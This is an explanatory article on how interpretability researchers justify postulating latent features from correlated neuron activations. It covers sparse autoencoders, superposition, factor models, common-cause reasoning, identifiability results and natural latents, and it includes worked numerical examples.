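# Justifying latent features that explain correlated neuron activations

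## From correlated neurons to a postulated feature

In research on artificial neural networks, a latent feature is a pattern of activity across many units that researchers interpret as representing one thing, although no single unit represents it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, postulate such features when they find units whose activity rises and falls together across inputs. Statisticians similarly use factor models to explain correlated test scores by an ability that nobody measured directly. For neural networks, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that can produce thousands of candidate features from one layer of a language model, most of them unnamed.

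A neural network computes in layers, which are made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, applies a simple function to it and outputs a single number. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron outputs one number per token. A layer's activation vector for a token is the list of all its neurons' outputs for that token.

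Suppose a layer of three neurons produces the activation vectors (3, 4, 2), (0, 0, 2), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0) on four tokens. The first two neurons always move together, so their Pearson correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, is 1. The third is active on half the tokens whether or not the other two are active, so its correlation with each of them is 0. On real networks, researchers compute these correlations over millions of tokens. Attributing the activity of the first two neurons to a single underlying cause is an inference that the correlations alone do not establish.

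### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If every neuron stood for one thing, there would be little need to postulate features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by a team at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. One team member scored a sample of the model's neurons for interpretability without knowing which of the items he was scoring were neurons. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that he could not form even a hypothesis about what it represented.

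Image classifiers also have neurons that respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites odder examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in another classifier, ResNet50. One neuron there responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

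Single neurons can still be useful units for explaining a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that makes the model Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form after a subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set all others to their average values. About 200 neurons preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, a set as small as the one they found using SAE units. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured the block's output after a further mixing step, where the sets needed were about a hundred times larger. A small group of neurons can therefore be enough for one task, but each neuron may also take part in other tasks, so it is still hard to say what each one stands for.

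### Directions and superposition

The solution is to read neurons together rather than one at a time. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron in a layer, and its reading on an input is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. In the three-neuron layer, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on the vector (3, 4, 2). Reading a single neuron is the special case where that neuron has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

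A network's features may lie along slanted directions because, in some parts of the network, nothing favours the coordinate axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can change the coordinates of a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word), reverse the change in the next set of weights, and get a network that behaves identically. In layers where a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the axes are special, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the units in such layers.

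Experimental evidence supports looking for features along directions that don't align with individual neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) clustered the activation vectors of a 256-neuron layer in an image classifier to find 256 directions. They scored each neuron and each direction by how much its five most strongly activating images resembled one another, and the directions scored higher. The result is only suggestive, because they measured resemblance with a neural network whose agreement with human viewers was decent at best.

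Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using slanted, overlapping directions. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. If there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

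Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

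This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove small false readings, and features that are rarely active are seldom active at the same time. The scheme therefore depends on features being rarely active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) writes this requirement as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer features active at any moment than there are neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

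It is unsettled whether large language models work this way. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis, not an established fact, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a network has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though no features overlap.

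### How a sparse autoencoder finds its latents

The ideas behind this approach are older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of a concept spread over many units to Hinton's work of 1986. They trace the idea of explaining a signal by a few elements from a large stock to vision science, where Olshausen and Field (1996) decomposed natural images in this way and compared the elements with cells in the visual cortex. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method was later used on language. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues applied it to word embeddings and asked annotators to spot the word that did not belong in a group; accuracy rose from 57% on the raw dimensions to 71% on the sparse ones. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and the Anthropic team applied SAEs to language models, and by mid-2024 researchers had used them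 on models with billions of parameters.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength *f* for each of its *m* latents, the learned units that are its candidates for features:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here *wᵢ* is a list of weights, *b* is an offset common to all latents, and *cᵢ* is an offset for latent *i* which, when negative, acts as a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up directions, each multiplied by its strength:

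x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The set of directions *d* is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Each direction is fixed at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

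The three-neuron layer is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the dictionary has four latents, one more than the layer has neurons. The encoder weights equal the directions, *b* is zero, and the vector is (3, 4, 2).

| Latent | Direction | Reading | Offset c | Strength f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
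| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The decoder gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), an exact reconstruction from two latents. Latent 4 shows interference because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1, which gives it a reading of 3 that its offset has to cancel. That offset would also hide a real but weak occurrence of latent 4.

With λ = 0.1, the loss on this vector is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7. If the three neurons themselves serve as the dictionary, the strengths become 3, 4 and 2, the reconstruction is still exact, and the loss is 0.9. Over the four tokens introduced earlier, the total loss is 1.4 with the slanted direction and 1.8 without it. The loss is lower with the slanted direction because two of the neurons are active together in a fixed ratio, so one latent at strength 5 can replace those neurons at 3 and 4. If they had been active on different tokens, latent 1 would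 not have reduced the loss. The loss falls in the same way whatever the reason for the correlation, so a low loss alone cannot show what, if anything, the latent corresponds to.

The penalty also makes training settle on strengths that are slightly too low, because lowering both strengths by 0.05 raises the squared error by 0.005 but reduces the penalty by 0.01. Newer designs deal with this in different ways. A Top-k SAE keeps only the *k* largest strengths on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each latent and leaves any strength above it unchanged.

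Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer of 512 neurons, training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They looked most closely at an SAE with 4,096 latents, one of which is active mostly on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity most closely tracks the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part, so anyone inspecting the neurons one by one would have missed the feature.

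### Learned first, described later

The loss has no term for Arabic or any other subject. The SAE takes in activation vectors and returns directions and strengths. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and tries to say what they share. In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the job to reverse engineering a compiled program whose variable names are gone. The engineer has to work out where one variable ends and the next begins, and then what each one means.

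So a latent begins as an unnamed feature and may remain one. Of the 4,096 latents in that dictionary, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. The researchers examined four in detail, for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). They picked these because they could check them with simple rules about characters. For larger samples, they used automatic description.

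A latent can respond to a consistent pattern before researchers know what the pattern is. Three latents in the dictionary were active on base64 strings. One preferred letters and another digits, but the third followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it was especially active on a token that decodes to six spaces. It was picking out strings that encode ordinary text.

Other latents may never receive a human description. Elhage and colleagues want their notion of a feature to include a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might rely on but no chemist had yet recognised. Barez and colleagues likewise define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description.

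### Three claims that need separate evidence

A researcher who calls a latent a feature may be making as many as three claims. The first is that the latent helps summarise the activations, because a dictionary that includes it can reproduce the neurons' activations from the strengths of a few latents. The second is that the network uses the latent, meaning that later computation depends on how strongly its direction is active. The third is that the latent represents something that can be put into words, such as "text in Arabic script".

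The SAE's loss depends only on its summary of the activations. Arabic characters follow one another in ordinary writing, so a layer that processes text will show correlated activity on them whether or not anything later in the network uses that correlation. Bricken and colleagues say that their latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data without any relevance to the network's function. Because the SAE is not trained on downstream effects, the researchers could use those effects as an independent check. When they set the Arabic latent to zero, the model predicted Arabic text less well. They also deliberately chose a weak method because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover patterns from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

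Whether a network uses a direction and whether that direction has a clear meaning are also separate questions. A network may depend on a direction that nobody can describe, or it may not use the information in a direction that is easy to describe. Even a latent that is both used and describable can account for very little of what the layer does. If it is active on only 0.1% of tokens, other latents account for nearly everything else.

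In practice, researchers tend to conflate these claims. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) remarks that latents are "commonly interpreted as features used by the model during its computation", an interpretation that treats a unit trained to summarise activations as something the model uses. Barez and colleagues combine more than one claim in their definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. Other researchers define the term differently. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether a network is in some sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar latents in two separately trained models was evidence that the features are real.

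## What correlation can and cannot establish

A researcher who postulates a feature because neurons are active together is inferring a hidden cause from a correlation. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, gave this inference its best-known form in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956 after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, his principle applies to any two events A and B that occur together more often than chance would produce:

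P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Under Reichenbach's common cause principle, if events A and B are correlated, then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. A common cause C must make each event more likely. It must also account for the whole correlation, which means that A and B are independent of each other both when C occurs and when it does not. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B.

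His example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. The two illnesses are independent within each kind of night, tainted or not. The correlation appears only when the two kinds are combined.

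The same arithmetic works for neurons. If 10% of tokens come from chemistry papers, and each of two neurons is active on 80% of those tokens and 10% of the rest, both are active on 7.3% of tokens, compared with 2.9% if they were independent. The shared cause explains the general pattern, but not necessarily any single case. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064 / 0.073, or 88%. Likewise, when both neurons are active, there is a 12% chance that the token does not come from a chemistry paper.

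Finding a quantity that screens off two neurons from each other does not show that it causes their activity. If Y screens off X from Z, then Y may cause both, X may cause Z through Y, or Z may cause X through Y. All three structures produce the same pattern of independence. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, adds that a common cause may fail to screen off its effects from each other, for example when they share a second common cause.

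Philosophers of probability have proved that, for any correlation, one can enlarge the probability model to include a common cause that meets all of Reichenbach's conditions. The claim that some hidden variable explains a correlation therefore rules nothing out by itself. It becomes testable only when a researcher adds requirements, such as that the network computes the variable or that changing the variable changes the neurons' activations.

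### The one-factor model

Neurons output graded numbers, and for these statisticians use factor models. The simplest has one latent variable *z*, an unobserved quantity that influences several observed ones. If *z* and every neuron's activation are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the model is:

xᵢ = aᵢz + eᵢ

The loading *aᵢ* measures how strongly neuron *i* depends on *z*. The remainder *eᵢ* covers everything else that affects the neuron. The model assumes that the remainders are independent of *z* and of one another, so the correlation between neurons *i* and *j* is *aᵢ* × *aⱼ*.

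If three neurons have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between neurons 1 and 2, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between neurons 1 and 3, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between neurons 2 and 3. Among inputs with the same value of *z*, only the remainders vary, so all three correlations drop to zero.

A researcher who has only the correlations can calculate the loadings from them. The squared loading of neuron 1 is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is again 0.8. But three neurons are a weak test of the model, because it has three loadings to fit three correlations. The model can still fail. For example, correlations of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 would require neuron 1 to have a squared loading of 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 1.63, which is more than the neuron's entire variance.

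A fourth neuron makes the test stricter, since there are now six correlations and only four loadings. Under the model, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ must be equal, where r₁₂ is the correlation between neurons 1 and 2. If the fourth loading is 0.5, all three products are 0.168. Data that pass this test are consistent with a single latent variable, but they may have arisen in another way, and the test does not show what the variable is.

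Researchers can misread a factor that fits well. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to many language models' scores on a set of benchmark tasks. Such factors are supposed to measure abilities, but the dominant one appeared to be a proxy for model size, which developers choose and nobody needs to infer from test scores. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what its users think it captures.

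### Two sets of latent variables for one covariance matrix

With two or more latent variables, correlations do not determine the loadings. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be uncorrelated latent variables with variance 1, and let their loadings on three neurons be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If nothing else contributes to the activations, neuron 1's activation equals *s₁*, neuron 2's equals *s₁* + *s₂*, and neuron 3's equals *s₂*.

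Now define two other latent variables, *t₁* = (*s₁* + *s₂*)/√2 and *t₂* = (*s₁* − *s₂*)/√2. They are also uncorrelated and have variance 1. Their loadings are (1, 2, 1)/√2 and (1, 0, −1)/√2. The covariances, which measure how far the neurons vary together before any rescaling, come out the same either way:

| Quantity | From s₁ and s₂ | From t₁ and t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of neuron 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
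| Variance of neuron 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Variance of neuron 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Covariance of 1 and 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Covariance of 1 and 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | ½ − ½ = 0 |
| Covariance of 2 and 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

In the original account, neurons 1 and 3 share no latent variables, whereas in the rotated one they share both, and the effects of the two variables on the neurons' covariance happen to cancel. Rotating the original pair of latent variables by any other angle gives another solution, so there are infinitely many. Collecting more data does not help to choose among them if the researcher looks only at covariances.

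Sparsity can favor one of two accounts that fit the data equally well. An input that activates only *s₁*, at strength 1, produces the activation vector (1, 1, 0). The rotated account needs both of its latent variables to produce this vector, each at strength 1/√2, or about 0.71. It also needs both for every other input that activates only one of the original pair, so the original account uses half as many latent variables on such inputs.

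But which account is sparser depends on how often *s₁* and *s₂* are active together. When both are active at strength 1, the vector is (1, 2, 1), which the rotated account can rebuild from *t₁* alone. Suppose that, of 100 inputs, 45 activate only *s₁*, 45 activate only *s₂*, and 10 activate both equally. The original account then uses 110 activations in total and the rotated one uses 190. If instead 10 inputs activate only *s₁*, 10 activate only *s₂*, and 80 activate both equally, the totals are 180 and 120, so the rotated account is sparser.

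An SAE can also learn a third latent for the combination (1, 2, 1), in which case it needs only 100 activations in either case, one per input. A preference for sparsity can thus produce a separate latent for a combination even if the network computes only the two parts. An SAE with a ReLU also cannot produce negative strengths. An input that activates only *s₂* requires *t₂* at strength −0.71, so the SAE would need an additional latent that points the opposite way.

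### What makes latent variables identifiable

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its latent variables, except for differences that don't matter, such as their order and scale. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, achieves this by requiring the latent variables to be independent, not just uncorrelated. Two variables are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other.

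In the pairs above, *t₁* equals *t₂* whenever only *s₁* is active, and *t₁* equals −*t₂* whenever only *s₂* is active. The rotated variables are uncorrelated overall, but the value of one often determines the size of the other. On a scatter plot, two independent variables that are usually zero form a cross whose arms lie along the axes. Rotating the plot moves the arms off the axes, so the original orientation can be recovered from their direction.

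The method fails for Gaussian variables because two independent ones with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle. The standard result therefore requires that at most one latent variable is Gaussian. It also requires that the neurons are linear mixtures of the latent variables and, in its basic form, that there are no more latent variables than neurons. For language models, the independence condition is hard to defend because topics, scripts and grammatical forms occur together in ordinary text. Superposition, if it occurs, also violates the limit on the number of latent variables.

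Sparse dictionary learning, the branch of statistics that SAEs draw on, relaxes both conditions. It allows more latents than neurons and does not require full independence, but it assumes that each activation vector is a sum of only a few directions. Even with this assumption, the data may not determine how strongly each latent activates. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different latents.

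The three-latent dictionary above has this problem. The vector (2, 3, 1) equals both 2 × (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) + (1, 2, 1). Each sum uses two latents, but researchers relying on different sums would disagree about whether the latent for (0, 1, 1) is active.

The classical remedy is a condition called restricted isometry. For every combination of a few latents whose directions have length 1, the squared length of the rebuilt vector must stay close to the sum of the squared strengths. The dictionary in the example violates this condition, because (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) is the zero vector even though all three strengths are nonzero. Rescaling the directions to length 1 does not fix this. A large dictionary has far too many combinations to check, so Nelson and colleagues impose the condition only on latents that are active on pairs of inputs drawn from the data. Their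 modified SAEs came close to satisfying it.

Their proof also needs varied data in which no two latents always occur together, since no amount of data could separate two that did. Reconstruction must be accurate, and the encoder must be able to find the right strengths, which the simple encoders of ordinary SAEs may be unable to do. When all these conditions hold, two training runs with unlimited data should produce nearly the same dictionary and strengths, apart from order and sign. In practice, separate runs on the same data often disagree. Even complete agreement would not show that the network uses these latents, though Nelson and colleagues treat agreement as a prerequisite for answering that question.

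All of these results assume that latent variables combine linearly. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that if the function that turns latent variables into data may take any form, no method can be guaranteed to recover independent latent variables from data alone. To see why, one can stretch each of two independent latent variables so that it becomes a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The rotation doesn't change the joint distribution, so the new pair is still independent and has the same distribution as the old one, but each new variable depends on both old ones.

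A model that converts the new pair back into the old pair before generating the data will fit exactly as well as the original, so no amount of data can favour one over the other without further assumptions about the model or the data. The result does not apply to independent component analysis, which allows only linear operations, because stretching is not linear. An SAE's decoder is also linear, but researchers chose that design rather than discovering it in the network. The theory explains how a researcher could find a layer's features if the layer represents them as sparse, linear and sufficiently distinct directions, but whether it does so is a separate empirical question.

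### The same correlations without a common cause

Even a unique solution to a latent-variable model may describe something that does not exist, because other mechanisms can produce the same correlations. For example, the neurons may influence one another directly. Suppose neuron 1 feeds neuron 2 with weight 0.56, and neuron 3 receives input from neuron 1 with weight about 0.36 and from neuron 2 with weight about 0.22, with independent noise added to neurons 2 and 3. After rescaling to variance 1, the correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same as in the one-factor example. If the noise and the first neuron are Gaussian, observation alone cannot distinguish the two models.

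In a standard language model, neurons in the same layer do not feed one another, so this explanation applies only across layers. But neurons in one layer may read from overlapping sets of earlier neurons. Suppose the earlier layer has 100 independent neurons of equal variance, and later neurons 1, 2 and 3 add up 64, 49 and 36 of them. If these sets overlap as much as randomly chosen sets would on average, neurons 1 and 2 share about 31 inputs. Their correlation is 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56, and the other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42.

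The neurons in this network share many small inputs, and no single upstream quantity corresponds to *z*. A one-factor model would still fit the three neurons perfectly, and a researcher could not tell from the correlations alone that the network contained a hundred independent causes. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson used the same argument in 1916 against those who explained correlated test scores by one general ability.

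Correlations may also come from the text. In the chemistry example, one neuron might respond to chemical names and the other, separately, to units of measurement. The document's topic explains why both are active, but the network need not represent that topic anywhere. Sampling can make this problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Elliott Sober in which sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over several centuries. Years with high sea levels mostly have high bread prices too, although neither affects the other and they have no evident common cause.

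The usual reply is that successive years are not independent samples, so the matching trends are not evidence of a probabilistic correlation. Successive tokens in a document aren't independent either, so a million tokens from 200 long documents contain far less evidence of a general association than a million tokens each drawn from a different document.

A constraint can also make two quantities correlate when neither causes the other. If a 2 kg brick breaks in two by chance, you can work out the weight of one piece from the weight of the other. Some normalisation steps in neural networks subtract the average of a vector from each of its entries. If the entries were independent with equal variance beforehand, this gives each pair a correlation of −1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of entries. The correlation is −0.5 for three entries and negligible for thousands.

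### One distribution, three explanations

In *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016), Kruis and Maris prove that three models of units that can only be on or off produce identical distributions, so the distribution alone cannot show which model generated the data. In the Curie-Weiss model, which physicists developed for magnets, the units influence one another directly. In the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for tests, a latent ability affects every answer. In the third model, the units are independent causes of a common effect, and the data include only cases in which the effect occurred.

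Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, with no bias toward either, and let *S* be their sum. In the Curie-Weiss model, the probability of each pattern is proportional to exp(½*S*²). This is e², or about 7.39, when the units agree (*S* = ±2), and 1 when they disagree (*S* = 0). Agreement is therefore about 7.39 times as likely as disagreement, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76.

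The latent variable comes from an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to this model. If *θ* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of exp(*Sθ*) is exp(½*S*²). Since *S* is the sum of the units, exp(*Sθ*) is a product with one factor per unit, so the units are independent given *θ*. Each unit is +1 with probability e^θ / (e^θ + e^−θ). This is the Rasch model, and its units agree exactly as often as those of the magnet.

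Selecting which cases to record can produce the same figure even when the variables are independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently, and some event always follows when they agree but follows only 13.5% of the time (1/e²) when they disagree. Someone who records only the cases in which the event occurred will see agreement 7.39 times as often as disagreement. Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem when they choose inputs by how active certain neurons are. If two independent neurons are each active on 10% of tokens, and a researcher keeps only the tokens on which at least one is active, the two will appear negatively correlated.

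The equivalence doesn't hold for every Rasch model, because the latent variable must follow a particular distribution that depends on the number of units and their individual preferences. The proof also covers only observational data. Forcing one unit to +1 should shift the others if the units influence one another directly, but not if a latent variable causes them all.

Kruis and Maris extend the result to the Ising model, in which each pair of units can have its own strength of interaction. The corresponding model in psychology has several latent variables, and their number depends partly on convention. This number is calculated from a table of interactions between units, whose diagonal entries represent each unit's interaction with itself and have no effect on the probabilities. For three units that all interact with strength 1, a diagonal of 1s gives one latent variable and a diagonal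 of 2s gives three. Both fit the data equally well, so the reason to choose the smaller number is simplicity.

Some psychologists have used this equivalence to rethink what latent variables mean. Epskamp (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, writes that it leads to a "strikingly different interpretation" of familiar latent-variable models. Kruis and Maris use the example of depression. In the common-cause account, sleeplessness, fatigue and poor concentration are separate effects of one underlying condition, but sleeplessness could also cause fatigue, which could then affect concentration. Latent-variable models fit such data well, and the equivalence explains how they could even if no single underlying condition existed.

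### What "cause" means inside a network

Researchers can see everything inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a patient or a theatre troupe. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as deterministic functions that researchers can measure exactly and alter at any point, but describes features as "unseen entities that we must posit", comparable to subatomic particles.

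In a deterministic network, the input determines every activation, so activations don't vary when the input is fixed. The complete input therefore screens off any two neurons from each other, which trivially satisfies Reichenbach's principle. Correlations appear only across a sample of many inputs, and the probabilities describe that sample.

The remainders in the factor model represent everything else in the input that affects each neuron, rather than random noise, and we have no general reason to expect these influences to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar difficulty in causal modelling. A theorem by Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma shows that deterministic causes produce the expected pattern of screening off if the influences left out of the model are independent. But assuming this independence comes close to assuming the common cause principle itself.

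The claim that a feature causes correlated activity can mean that some property of the text, such as its topic, makes both neurons active. This describes the data and how the neurons respond to it. The claim can also mean that an earlier part of the network computes a quantity and passes it to both neurons. This is a stronger claim about the mechanism, and a researcher can test it by changing that quantity and measuring how the neurons respond.

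A direction in the same layer cannot cause the neurons' activations in either sense, because its reading is a weighted sum of those activations. The encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with typing. Typing "L-e-w" is part of typing "Lewis" and so doesn't cause it. Similarly, a high reading along a direction is a fact about the neurons taken together, so it does not explain the activity of the neurons from which it is computed. It may still be a reliable sign of an upstream cause, and it may affect later layers.

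### Natural latents

If the same observations allow many sets of latent variables, it would help to know whether some must appear, in some form, in every adequate account. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address this with two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

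Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation holds if X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent's value is known, which is screening off without any requirement about causes. Redundancy holds if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine that value. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about the other.

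The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent variable. Suppose that M is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, and that R is redundant, so it can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. For any given value of M, the two computed values of R are then independent. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant, so M determines R.

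If Alice's latent variable is natural, every mediator Bob might use contains the information in hers. Conversely, if her variable is a mediator and every mediator Bob might use contains its information, then it is natural. Bob can choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially screens off X₁ from X₂, and Alice's variable can be a function of each only if it is redundant. Two natural latents for the same pair of observations determine each other, so they carry the same information.

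The theorem tolerates small errors in both conditions. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The majority result is approximately redundant, because both batches nearly always give the same answer. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

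The guarantee has conditions, however. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions, Bob's latent variable must account for the whole dependence between the observations, and both must divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. The three-neuron example shows how much the division matters. Neuron 1 equals *s₁*, neuron 2 equals *s₁* + *s₂*, and neuron 3 equals *s₂*. Different ways of sorting the neurons into two groups produce different natural latents:

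| X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent | How each group determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Neurons 2 and 3 | s₁ | Neuron 1; neuron 2 minus neuron 3 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 3 | s₂ | Neuron 2 minus neuron 1; neuron 3 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | Neuron 2 | s₁ + s₂ | Neuron 1 plus neuron 3; neuron 2 |

In each row, fixing the latent variable also fixes the neuron that stands alone, so the groups are independent and mediation holds. In the last row, the latent variable is a multiple of *t₁*, one of the rotated variables that sparsity was supposed to rule out. So the theorem establishes uniqueness only for a given division of the neurons, which a researcher still has to justify.

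Often no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only when a function of X₁ always equals a function of X₂ and the two observations are otherwise independent. If each of the three neurons counts as a separate observation and *s₁* and *s₂* are independent, neurons 1 and 3 have nothing in common. The only latent that can be computed from each neuron alone is then a constant, which does not explain why neuron 2 correlates with the others. The latent variable *z* in the one-factor model also fails, because it is a mediator but is not redundant. If everything is Gaussian, neuron 1 accounts for 64% of the variance in *z*, neuron 3 for only 36%, and all three together for 77%.

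### Redundancy in a direction spread over many neurons

Observations that are not redundant individually can become redundant when grouped. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. A single roll reveals little about the bias, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 should each give nearly the same estimate. Similarly, if 100 neurons each have a loading of 0.6 on one latent variable, and all the quantities are Gaussian with independent remainders, either half of the neurons accounts for about 97% of the latent variable's variance. Strict redundancy is measured in bits, so it would apply to a coarse version of the variable, such as whether it is high or low.

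A direction with weight on many neurons might therefore qualify, but having weight on many neurons does not by itself make it redundant. Reading the direction may require all of its neurons, with errors in one group cancelling errors in another. The Arabic latent from the Anthropic study has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and no single neuron is likely to determine whether the latent is active. Two groups of 13 and 14 neurons might each do so, and a researcher could check by training a separate predictor on each group and comparing their predictions on new text.

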